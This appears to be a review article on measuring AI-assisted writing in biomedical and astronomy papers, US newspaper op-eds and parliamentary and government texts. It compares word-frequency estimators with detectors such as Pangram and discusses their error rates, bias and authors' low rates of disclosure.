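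They then ordered the 379 style words from the earlier study from rare to common and looked for the cut-off that gave the highest minimum, leaving out cut-offs where the statistical error was too large. For abstracts from December 2025, the minimum was 11% with the 200 rarest words and 68% with the best cut-off. At the best cut-off, nearly every paper contains a listed word, so m should be close to 1 and the minimum close to the true value.

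The team applied this to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, calculating expected frequencies by fitting a straight line to data from 2018 to 2022. The estimated share for full papers was 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. In a simulation with 100,000 artificial documents a year, the method's estimates were within two percentage points of the true share.

The simulation was an easy test, though, because its expected frequencies were correct by construction and the simulated authors who used a model otherwise wrote like everyone else. Both conditions can fail in real papers.

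One problem is that a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, ran the calculation on the full text of astronomy papers, whose median length grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. The estimate for 2025 was 47% using marker words and 51% using ten neutral words, including "galaxy" and "temperature". Nobody has published the same check for the biomedical papers, so the 77% and 89% figures are less secure than the simulation suggests.

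Holzwarth and colleagues repeated their analysis on random 255-word extracts, which mostly removes the length problem. For 2025, they estimated model use in 57% of extracts from Discussion sections, 54% of abstracts and 28% of extracts from Methods sections.

The formula also overshoots if the authors who use models are the ones who seldom used the listed words before. Imagine that half of all authors use a listed word in 90% of their papers and never touch a model, while the other half used one in 50% of papers and now let a model put one in every time. The expected share is 70% and the observed share 95%, so the formula gives 25/30, or 83%, when the truth is 50%. Something like this may be happening. With a fixed word list, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest. Weighted by number of papers, these average about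 61%, but the same list applied to the whole collection gave 68%. (Some papers name no country, so the comparison is rough.)

Saad and Ting's own method counts marker words in proportion to a paper's length. They used 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a model to measure how often model-assisted astronomers use those words. Their estimate is 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026, and every variant they tried gave at least 36% for 2025. "More than half in 2025" therefore has reasonable support in two fields, but "nine in ten" has weaker support.

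### How "most" and 12.4% can both be right

In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), Richard She, a biologist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, ran Pangram on full papers from 13 biomedical journals, leaving out the Methods sections. Pangram scores overlapping passages of several hundred words, so it can find a single machine-written passage in a paper otherwise written by a person. It labelled at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the 2025 papers and in none of 1,000 papers from 2021. When models rewrote the abstract, introduction or discussion of ten older papers, Pangram detected every section rewritten by three of the models and most of those by a newer version of ChatGPT.

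| Estimate | Texts | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts, 2024 | surplus style words | at least 13.5% |
| Gray | articles in all fields, 2024 | surplus of articles with two or more marker words | at least 12% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | biomedical papers, 2025 | model-favoured vocabulary anywhere in the main text | 77% |
| Richard She | papers in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | at least one passage that Pangram labels AI-written | 12.4% |

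Gray's figure and Richard She's are close only by coincidence. Gray's is a lower bound on all model use in 2024, while She's 12.4% is a direct count of heavy use a year later. Most of the difference between Gray's figure and Holzwarth's arises because Holzwarth's covers a later year and is an estimate rather than a lower bound. Even for 2024 abstracts, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 31%, while the older method gave a minimum of 13.5% on a larger collection.

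The gap between 77% and 12.4% has more to do with how heavily authors used models. An author who writes a Discussion and has a model fix the English may end up with a few extra uses of "crucial" and "additionally". That is enough for the word count, which can pick up a small trace of a model in several thousand words. Pangram needs a long passage that reads as machine-written, and lightly edited prose usually doesn't. The 2024 results fit this explanation. Pangram found almost nothing in that year's papers, although by the most cautious word count, models had been used on at least one abstract in seven or eight.

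The journals also differ. Richard She's sample includes *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where Kobak and colleagues found a surplus of only 7% in 2024, compared with 21% at the open-access publisher MDPI. The 12.4% figure would probably be higher for biomedical journals in general.

Out of 100 biomedical papers from 2025, a language model may have altered the wording of between 50 and 77 and written a long passage in a dozen or more.

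### Whether people have picked up the words

All the word-based figures depend on the assumption that, without language models, people would have kept writing much as they did before 2023. But researchers may be picking up marker words from chatbot prose, which would distort both these figures and the peer-review estimates. Kobak and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish this from direct use of a model. They expect the effect to be much smaller and slower, though they note some evidence that chatbot vocabulary has entered speech.

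Saad and Ting found that marker words do follow model use. Papers that disclosed using a model contained those words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate, while neutral words appeared at no more than 1.2 times the normal rate. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared word changes in later papers with the changes a model made when paraphrasing papers from before ChatGPT. Some of the changes in later papers came from new research topics, but others matched the model's changes. New topics therefore can't be the whole explanation, but people who imitate a model's style would produce the same match.

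The people writing the papers can also change, so *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of a conference on human-computer interaction, compares papers by the same authors over time.

Saad and Ting also varied the assumption about what people would have written without language models. Their estimate of the 2025 share is 54% if the pre-2020 trend in marker words continued, and about 80% if it stopped in 2020. Neither estimate accounts for people learning the marker words from chatbots, which would push the true share below 54%.

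Some authors instead avoid the best-known marker words. "Delve" declined after mid-2024, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. Saad and Ting estimate that assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in early 2023 and only 1.5 times by 2026. Imitation becomes a more serious worry each year because, as the excess in assisted papers shrinks, a small change in ordinary human vocabulary distorts the result more.

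The best reason to doubt that imitation explains most of the rise is a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, in which more than 70% of respondents said they used a language model for help with writing. If the survey is even roughly representative, direct use is common enough that imitation explains only a modest share of the rise.

### Fields, countries and journals

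Computer science shows the largest change in vocabulary in most comparisons. Within biomedicine, Kobak and colleagues found a surplus of about 20% in computational fields in 2024. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied their method to civil and environmental engineering abstracts and found a surplus of 15.3% in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. In Gray's data, articles with at least two marker words were 3.7 times as common in engineering in 2024 as in 2016 to 2022, but 1.3 times as common in law, history and philosophy. Gray suggests that scholars whose arguments depend on their prose may be more reluctant to let a model write it. Slow publication in the humanities could also hide recent use.

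The evidence on mathematics is conflicting. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports almost no shift in the vocabulary of mathematics papers, but Gray found a high rate of marker words in them, and the SnapJudge detector found many AI-generated passages in mathematical preprints. Formal notation leaves little room for style words, so counting words may miss much of the AI use.

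Both kinds of method find larger differences between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 85% for papers from South Korea in 2025, 82% for China, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. Pangram flagged passages in 32% of the South Korean papers, 26% of the Chinese ones and 7.4% of the American ones. Some detectors wrongly flag non-native writers, but Richard She read the suspect papers and thinks this is unlikely to explain the pattern. Translation and language correction are the obvious reason for the difference. Kobak and colleagues add that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the odd words, in which case part of the gap comes from the methods missing more of their use.

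### Disclosure

Most publishers ask authors to disclose when a model generated text, though many exempt copy-editing. Very few papers contain such a statement. Gray found 1,551 disclosures among about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in the Web of Science database (about 0.06%). Models probably helped write more than 10% of articles that year. In astronomy, Saad and Ting found a disclosure in 0.81% of 2025 papers, or about one for every 66 papers that showed signs of model use.

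Some authors who don't disclose AI use are within the rules, since polishing often needs no statement. Authors who do disclose mostly report harmless uses. In one sample that Gray cites, about 80% of the disclosures were for proofreading and editing, and only 3.5% were for generating text. Pangram classified six of the 5,077 papers in Richard She's sample as wholly AI-generated, and none of the six disclosed it, though their journals required it. He then checked 18 other 2025 papers by the same senior scientists, and Pangram classified only two as fully human-written.

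The AI detector Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36% of the 7,177 manuscripts sent to American Association for Cancer Research journals in the first half of 2025, but only 9% of submissions declared any use of AI.

Journal policies on AI don't seem to have slowed the growth of AI-assisted writing. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which appears to summarise the same analysis, reports that about 70% of journals had a policy and that their papers showed no detectable difference in AI-assisted writing from papers in journals without one.

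### Policy research

Nobody appears to have published an estimate for papers on AI governance or for think-tank reports, and the figures for other fields are only a rough guide. Work on AI governance comes partly from computer scientists, whose vocabulary has changed most, and partly from lawyers, whose vocabulary had changed little by 2024. Think tanks publish their own reports, so journals' disclosure rules don't apply to them.

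Philosophy may be the closest field to AI policy that anyone has measured, because its papers also persuade through argument. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a detector called MELD on 11,954 published papers and found that the share of text above its threshold had reached about 12% in 2026. The share of papers with at least one such passage could be well above 12%. Philosophy stood near the bottom of Gray's list two years earlier, so its rise suggests that law's low figure for 2024 is a poor guide to legal writing now. Noichl also found that AI-generated work is increasingly clogging philosophy's preprint servers.

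## Newspaper opinion pieces

Officials and voters are more likely to come across an argument about AI policy on a newspaper's opinion page than in a philosophy journal. Readers may want to know whether the senator, executive or professor named as the author wrote the piece. A corpus-level estimate can't show this, so the two main counts of AI text on American opinion pages used a document classifier, which assesses each piece separately. The larger count is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The more recent is *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026), by the technology editor of the news site Semafor. Both used the classifier Pangram, which researchers have also run on public comments to US regulators.

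### How a document classifier works

The simplest detectors use an existing language model, with no further training, to calculate how probable each word of a text is, given the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so a text made up mostly of them (one with low "perplexity") looks machine-written. But many people also write predictable prose, which these detectors can mistake for a chatbot's.

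Pangram's developers instead trained a neural network on labelled examples. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), they pair human texts with machine texts that closely match them. For a human-written 800-word op-ed against a fuel tax, for instance, they might have a language model write an op-ed of the same length against the tax, then train the network on both. Because the two texts share a subject, length and genre, the network has to learn differences in style. If all the machine examples were product descriptions, it might learn only to recognise op-eds.

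The developers also use negative mining, which generally means running a partly trained network over a large stock of human writing, collecting the texts it wrongly labels as AI, and training it again with those texts included. This reduces false positives, the errors that do most harm to named authors. It does little to help the network recognise text from language models released after its training.

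Pangram splits a long article into overlapping passages, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and combines these into an overall score and a label. If one passage in five scores 97% and the rest score under 5%, it labels the article "mixed". According to Albergotti, Pangram labels an article as AI if it finds that more than 80% of the text is AI-generated.

Pangram's labels also include degrees of confidence, and Russell and colleagues reduced them to three groups. They counted "human" and "unlikely AI" as human-written, and "highly likely AI" and "AI" as AI-generated. Their mixed group contains articles with both human-written and AI-generated passages, and articles labelled "possibly AI" or "likely AI", labels that indicate uncertainty about the whole text. They count both the AI-generated and mixed groups as "AI use". A mixed label does not show whether a model drafted a few paragraphs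 or rewrote sentences throughout.

### Accuracy in outside tests

Pangram reports very low false positive rates. A company blog post that Russell and colleagues cite gives 0.001% for news text, and the spokesperson who spoke to Semafor gave 0.01%. Independent tests have mostly found somewhat higher but still low rates. Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago measured 0.08% on news in 2025. According to Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?*, they also found that Pangram missed at most 0.33% of AI-written news.

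Two studies from May 2026 compared Pangram with other detectors. *Synthetic Sources?* tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and research abstracts, and on new texts from three recent models. Neither detector made a mistake, though with only 200 human texts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* ranks seven detectors by an overall accuracy score, with Pangram first at 0.982 and GPTZero second at 0.909. Originality.ai detected more AI text than its score of 0.897 suggests, but it also flagged more human text.

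The hardest test so far gave a much worse result. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. The models reduced each abstract to key points, then wrote a new abstract from the points. This is close to what the nurse did when she had a model turn her notes into a comment. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram 400 rewrites per model version, along with 5,000 abstracts written without a model.

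Pangram flagged only one of the 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate depended on which model did the rewriting, from 6.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 79.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the test. These rates use the count most generous to Pangram, which treats a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human. Averaged over the four broad fields of science, Pangram missed about a third of the rewrites.

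To find out why, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts, a detector trained on rewrites by one model version typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. Most detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still worked well on its newer ones, but detection fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Those two models' vocabulary also differed most from that of their predecessors. A detector can therefore work well for months and then fail when a company releases a new model.

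Running a separate detector for every model version brought the misses down to almost nothing, but this combination wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. One detector trained on all the versions together kept false flags below 1%, but it missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Pangram's results resemble the second design, with fewer false flags and more misses. (The company has since retired the version tested, so its successor may do better or worse.)

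Opinion pieces should be easier to classify than these abstracts because Pangram is less reliable on short texts. The abstracts were limited to 250 words, while the op-eds Russell and colleagues collected run to perhaps 800. But the sensitivity measured in one test may not hold for the models columnists use now. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Anthropic's Claude because of the company's terms, so they have no miss rate for one of the most widely used chatbots.

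### Non-native writers

Detectors got a reputation for bias in 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* recounts that the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven got wrong had unusually low perplexity. False flags fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and rose when it simplified the American ones, which is good evidence that limited vocabulary was causing the errors.

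The finding may not apply to longer texts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that its tool showed a significant gap only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper raises the same worry about autistic writers, though the evidence for them is so far anecdotal. The bias also varies by language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English pattern.

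Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used a much larger collection of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers, each with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. One of the three works for Wordvice, the company that did the editing. They ran 13 freely available detectors on the manuscripts from before ChatGPT. The false positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88.3% for RADAR and 100% for one of the simplest methods. The study has no manuscripts originally written by native speakers, so these rates alone don't show bias, because a detector could flag native speakers' writing just as often.

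After a native speaker corrected the same manuscript, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose to 31.6%, while that of another detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. If clumsy English were the only cause of false flags, both rates should have fallen. Editing may therefore make a writer more or less likely to be wrongly accused of using a language model, depending on the detector. Detectors with few false positives can also miss most machine-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Binoculars and three other free detectors missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

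Park and colleagues did not test Pangram, and the evidence on whether it is biased against non-native writers is indirect. *PNAS* publishes scientists from many countries, so one false flag in 5,000 abstracts makes a large bias unlikely, at least against people whose English a journal has edited. Richard She's reading of the flagged South Korean and Chinese papers also suggests there is no large bias. Neither is a proper test of Pangram on unedited writing by non-native speakers.

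### The 2025 audit

For *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram's detector labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, about 9% in all. Four of the eight authors worked for Pangram, though the lead and senior authors are at the University of Maryland.

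The share varied widely around the 9% average. It was 9.3% at papers with a circulation under 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic. The share was 31% among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8% among English articles. To check whether translation alone was triggering the detector, the researchers machine-translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. The AI scores fell by 13 points on average, so translation seems more likely to hide AI text than to create false flags.

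To check Pangram, they ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled human and 500 it had labelled AI. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the human articles but only 392 of the AI ones. If it disagreed at those rates across the whole collection, both detectors would flag 7.1% of all articles and GPTZero would flag another 1.8% that Pangram labels human, again about 9% in total. This estimate is rough because the sample left out mixed articles. Two detectors can thus give the same prevalence while disagreeing about which articles are AI, which is a reason to trust the total more than the label on any single article.

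Russell and colleagues collected 44,803 opinion pieces published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged 4.56% of those published in summer 2025 as containing AI text, 6.4 times the rate for the same papers' news articles (0.71%).

| Newspaper | News articles flagged | Opinion pieces flagged |
|---|---|---|
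| *Washington Post* | 0.55% | 5.51% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.74% | 4.99% |
| *New York Times* | 1.80% | 2.94% |
| All three | 0.71% | 4.56% |

About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, so fewer than 1 opinion piece in 100 was AI-generated throughout.

The share of opinion pieces that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, which Russell and colleagues describe as a 25-fold increase. The ratio means little, because Pangram would flag about 0.1% even if nobody used a model. It flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT. Allowing for false positives, the share rose from roughly zero to about 3%. It was still rising during 2025, since the summer figure is above the average for the year.

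Guest writers account for most of the AI use in opinion pieces. Veteran columnists at the three papers had a rate below 0.5%, while politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, and some used AI in every piece they published. The flagged pieces include work by Nobel laureates, senators and governors. Russell and colleagues suggest that guests lack the editorial routines and support of a newsroom. Busy officials who once relied on speechwriters may also now rely on a model, or their speechwriters may. The 6.4 ratio is therefore largely a difference between outsiders and staff, and is weak evidence about opinion writing itself.

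The audit has a good test of whether Pangram is simply reacting to how certain people write, although it covers news reporters rather than opinion writers. Russell and colleagues picked ten experienced reporters with several flagged articles in summer 2025 and collected 20,132 of their articles, old and new. Pangram flagged almost none from before ChatGPT, 15.7% from 2023 and 40.4% from 2025. If it were reacting to the reporters' natural style, it would have flagged their older articles too.

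Newspapers rarely tell readers when articles use AI. In the version of their study published at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026, Russell and colleagues found that five of 100 flagged news articles disclosed the use of AI. In a larger check of 200 articles, each from a different newspaper, seven disclosed it. Of those 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions and two banned it. The researchers also found false or invented claims in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and in five of 100 labelled human-written.

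Machine text also gets into newspapers through the people they quote. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram separately on quotations of at least 50 tokens (roughly 40 words), and it flagged a quotation in 1,376 articles. In 973 of them, Pangram labelled the article itself human-written. Passages this short are harder to classify, so some of the flags are probably wrong, but the pattern is plausible because reporters who write their own stories may still quote machine-written statements from companies or officials.

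### Semafor's count and the newspapers' rules

In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* criticising Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond market. Pangram scored it 100% AI. Druckenmiller did not deny it and told the news site NOTUS that he now writes everything with AI "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems".

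Albergotti then had Pangram check the 310 guest pieces that the *Journal*, the *Post* and the *Times* had published over the previous month. Ten (3.2%) were at least 80% AI and another 40 (12.9%) were partly AI. Of the 50 flagged pieces, 21 appeared in the *Journal*, 17 in the *Post* and 12 in the *Times*. These figures can't be compared directly with the 4.56% from summer 2025, because that share included staff columnists, who hardly use AI.

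The three papers have different rules:

- The *Times* prohibits AI in "developing and drafting guest essays".
- The *Post* makes guest writers confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software".
- The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended running Druckenmiller's piece. He called AI "a fact of modern life" and said that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it.

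Gigot's test resembles the ACUS definition of a computer-generated comment, which also depends on where the substance came from. Druckenmiller's piece can pass Gigot's test even if a model wrote every sentence. The *Post*'s wording seems broad enough to rule out an ordinary grammar checker. The *Financial Times* bans AI from the writing process. That August, after readers questioned a guest column, it added a note to the column and conceded that AI had been used to shorten the text.

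One of the pieces that Pangram labelled 100% AI was a *Post* column about universities and AI cheating by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. Schnell replied that the essay came from his own thinking, that he had then used ChatGPT "to refine a few arguments" and check the grammar, and that the *Post* had edited it several times after that. He added that he is from Venezuela and that there is evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

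The TOEFL experiment is real evidence of bias, but it concerns people who used no AI. Schnell says he used ChatGPT, so the dispute is over how much of the wording came from it. A score of 100% is hard to reconcile with light polishing, particularly after several rounds of human editing. A writer who supplied every argument and had a model rephrase them could get that score, and this may be what Schnell means by refining. Pangram can't distinguish that writer from one who typed a one-line prompt. Both would be breaking the *Post*'s rule as worded, and so would a writer who did only what Schnell describes.

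### Correcting for classifier error

Albergotti was surprised by how few pieces were AI-written, and reckoned that, if Pangram is accurate, 260 of the 310 writers had used their own brains. Testing this means correcting the flagged share for Pangram's errors. The correction has the same form as Holzwarth and colleagues' formula for biomedical papers, with a classifier in place of the word list:

true share = (observed − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

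For the agency in the earlier example, it turns the observed 18.8% back into the true 20%.

For Semafor's 3.2%, a reasonable false positive rate is 0.1%, from the op-eds published before ChatGPT. If Pangram also catches 99% of AI-written pieces, roughly in line with the Chicago test, then

true share = (3.2 − 0.1) / (99 − 0.1) = 3.1%

If it catches only 66%, about the average in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, then

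true share = (3.2 − 0.1) / (66 − 0.1) = 4.7%

The second figure would mean about 15 pieces instead of ten. Even this may be too low, because Nakajima and Mizuno counted any label other than fully human as a detection, while Semafor's ten pieces had to be at least 80% AI. On the other hand, op-eds are longer than abstracts, which may make AI text in them easier to detect. If every guest writer had used Muse-Glimmer, which is unlikely, the true share would be above 15%, because Pangram caught that model only a fifth of the time.

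If Pangram had a false positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 99%, the corrected figure would be 1.2% instead of 3.2%, and most of the ten flagged authors would have been wrongly flagged. None of the outside tests suggests that its false positive rate for the label "AI" is close to 2%, so probably nine or all ten of the flags are right. The 40 partly AI pieces are less certain because "mixed" labels added errors in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, although Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the older op-eds even with those labels included.

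Neither correction removes the uncertainty from a small count. Ten pieces in one month could easily have been six or 14 by chance, and this uncertainty matters about as much as the choice between the two sensitivities.

### Opinion pieces about AI policy

Nobody has published the share of AI text in opinion pieces about AI policy. Russell and colleagues sorted articles into 17 broad subjects, plus obituaries and "other", none of which is AI. A column on AI regulation could fall under politics and government, science and technology, or the economy.

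Science and technology is the nearest category to AI policy, and it had the highest rate of flagged opinion pieces, 9.0% in 2025, up from 1.2%. The category makes up about 2% of the opinion collection, and if that share held in 2025, the 9.0% represents only about 14 flagged pieces. A language model assigned the subjects, and it agreed with human readers only 77% of the time. The rate could be high because writers in this category know the technology well and use it more, but it could also be partly chance.

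AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the audit team had extended the opinion collection to 53,138 pieces, rescored them all with Pangram 3.3 and posted the data for download. Searching the collection for pieces about AI regulation, then checking the labels for staff and guest writers separately, would give a first estimate of how many are machine-written. The estimate would cover only three national newspapers, so it would miss the local papers where machine-written text is most common.

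## Governments' own texts

Politicians were among the guest columnists whose op-eds Pangram flagged most often, but they and their staff write far more for official publication than for newspapers. Parliaments and ministries publish the motions, statements and draft policies that start most of the argument over AI rules, including the proposals that citizens comment on. Governments also use AI to sort those comments, but published texts don't show this use.

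### Parliamentary texts in Britain and Sweden

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for AI writing in two kinds of text. These were the written statements in which British ministers inform Parliament of decisions and events, and motions, which are proposals by members of the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag.

The researchers used British statements from 2014 to 2020 and Swedish motions up to mid-2021 as their sample of human writing. They picked 1,400 texts in each language and had a version of Google's Gemini summarise each one. In a new session, a model then wrote a full text from each summary. Gemini wrote all the Swedish texts and half of the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest. The procedure imitates a politician who gives a chatbot a few key points.

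Their classifier is far simpler than Pangram's neural network. It is a list of words and two-word phrases, each with a weight. The starting weight depends on how often the word occurs in each set:

starting weight = (count in machine texts − count in human texts) / (count in both)

A word that occurs 90 times in the machine texts and 30 times in the human ones starts with a weight of 60/120, or 0.5. A word that only people used starts at −1. The program then classifies the training passages repeatedly. After each round, it lowers the weights of words in human passages that it labelled as AI and raises the weights of words in machine passages that it labelled as human. To classify a new passage, it adds up the weights of all its words and phrases, plus a constant, and labels the passage as AI if the total is zero or more.

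With this design, anyone can see why the program flagged a passage. For example, "United Kingdom" counts towards AI and "UK" towards a human author. One machine-written passage had a total of 13.6, which fell to 8.8 when the researchers changed "United Kingdom" to "UK". After seven such replacements it was still 2.9. An online tool that promises to make AI text sound human barely changed the total. When the researchers asked Gemini for a more human-sounding version, the total fell to about −0.3, although the passage became much shorter. This was only one passage, but it suggests that a writer can get past the classifier by asking a chatbot to rewrite the text.

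On passages of at least 30 words not seen in training, the classifier was right 95.0% of the time in English and 97.2% in Swedish. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human passages in English and 4.3% in Swedish, too many for a collection where few texts are likely to be machine-written. The researchers reduced these errors in two ways. They first classified each document as a single unit, since longer texts are easier to classify. They then classified the paragraphs separately, ignored those with totals close to zero, and counted a document if at least one paragraph was still labelled as AI.

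| UK year | Whole statement | At least one paragraph | Swedish session | Whole motion | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

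The Swedish figures for whole motions are the most convincing. The classifier flagged only one motion from the 2021–22 session, which ended before ChatGPT came out, and the share it flags has risen in every session since.

The British figures are weaker because they rest on few statements. The whole-statement rate rose ninefold between 2025 and 2026, to 2.1%. In 2021 one flagged statement made up 0.13% of the total, which implies that ministers issue roughly 770 a year. The first four months of 2026 probably produced 300 to 400, so 2.1% is about seven statements, and a new habit in one department could account for all of them.

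Another problem with the paragraph figures for Britain is that they rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year. Something other than chatbots was therefore increasing the number of flags, perhaps new subjects and stock phrases that did not occur in the statements from 2014 to 2020. That drift has presumably continued, and the change of government in July 2024 brought in new ministers with their own phrases. If false flags had kept growing by about a percentage point a year, they would make up roughly half of the 15.5% for 2026. Suvanto and colleagues conclude that over 15% of the British texts contain an AI-generated paragraph, but that is better read as an upper figure. Drift alone is unlikely, though, to have doubled the rate in a single year.

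The classifier may also have erred in the other direction. It learned only from the output of recent models, so it may have missed more of what the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 wrote. If so, AI use was higher in the early years than the table shows and has risen less steeply since.

Sweden has the higher rate for whole documents and Britain the higher rate for single paragraphs. The researchers warn against comparing the two countries, because the languages differ and the models don't write equally well in both. The documents differ too. This is only a guess, but a member who wants to file many motions might have a chatbot write a whole one, while an official drafting a minister's statement might paste a generated paragraph into an otherwise standard text.

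No author in either collection disclosed using a language model. The researchers searched the texts for "ChatGPT", "Copilot", "language model" and similar terms, and read every match. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents and name the tool, but its advice is not binding.

A few legislators have been open about using language models to draft laws. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes two cases from 2023. A Brazilian city councillor named Rosário got a complete draft ordinance, with justifications, from a 49-word prompt, and the city enacted it before learning how he had written it. In Massachusetts, state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI models, including ChatGPT. He said he favoured others doing the same "as long as it's clear".

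Suvanto and colleagues removed all punctuation before training so that their classifier could not rely on it. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) counts em dashes in US congressional press releases from 2021 to 2025 and reports a clear rise. Chatbots use em dashes more than people do, but the study can't show that a model wrote any particular release. It also can't show what share of the text models wrote, since staff may copy the habit from what they read.

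### Press releases, websites and AI policy documents

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the earliest figures for an international body. It applies the mixture estimator from the peer-review study to 15,919 press releases by United Nations country teams. The estimated share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 10.1% that summer and 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

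These estimates are slightly too high. In tests on mixtures with known shares of AI text, like those for the peer reviews, the method gave 2.5% when the true share was zero and 13.1% when it was 10%. Subtracting about three points leaves almost nothing for early 2023 and around 11% for the third quarter of 2024. Teams in Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest estimate, at about 20%, while the other regions were between 11% and 14%. Growth slowed in 2024, possibly because most people willing to use a model were already doing so, or because newer models had become harder to detect. The data end in September 2024, so the UN figure doesn't cover anything written since then.

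Government websites show much less AI text than commercial ones. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the pages through a free version of Pangram's EditLens and counted those that scored at least 0.2 on its scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In the first half of 2026, 9.4% of .com pages reached that score, compared with 4.6% of .org pages, 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages.

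The .gov figure comes from only 669 pages, of which about five were flagged. The Pew Research Center, where Bestvater and colleagues work, reports in its methodology that the detector flagged around 1% of all pages even before ChatGPT, but only roughly 0.3% of .gov pages in 2021 and 2022. In the pooled .gov samples since mid-2023, it flagged about 1.3%, so there has probably been a small real rise on American government sites, though the figures for single half-years are too noisy to show a trend.

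Old pages also lower the figure. In the July 2026 snapshot, 35% of pages with a known publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing, compared with 10% of all pages. The researchers did not split the newer pages by type of site. If government sites keep more old pages online than companies do, a smaller share of their pages would show signs of AI writing even if their staff used models just as much.

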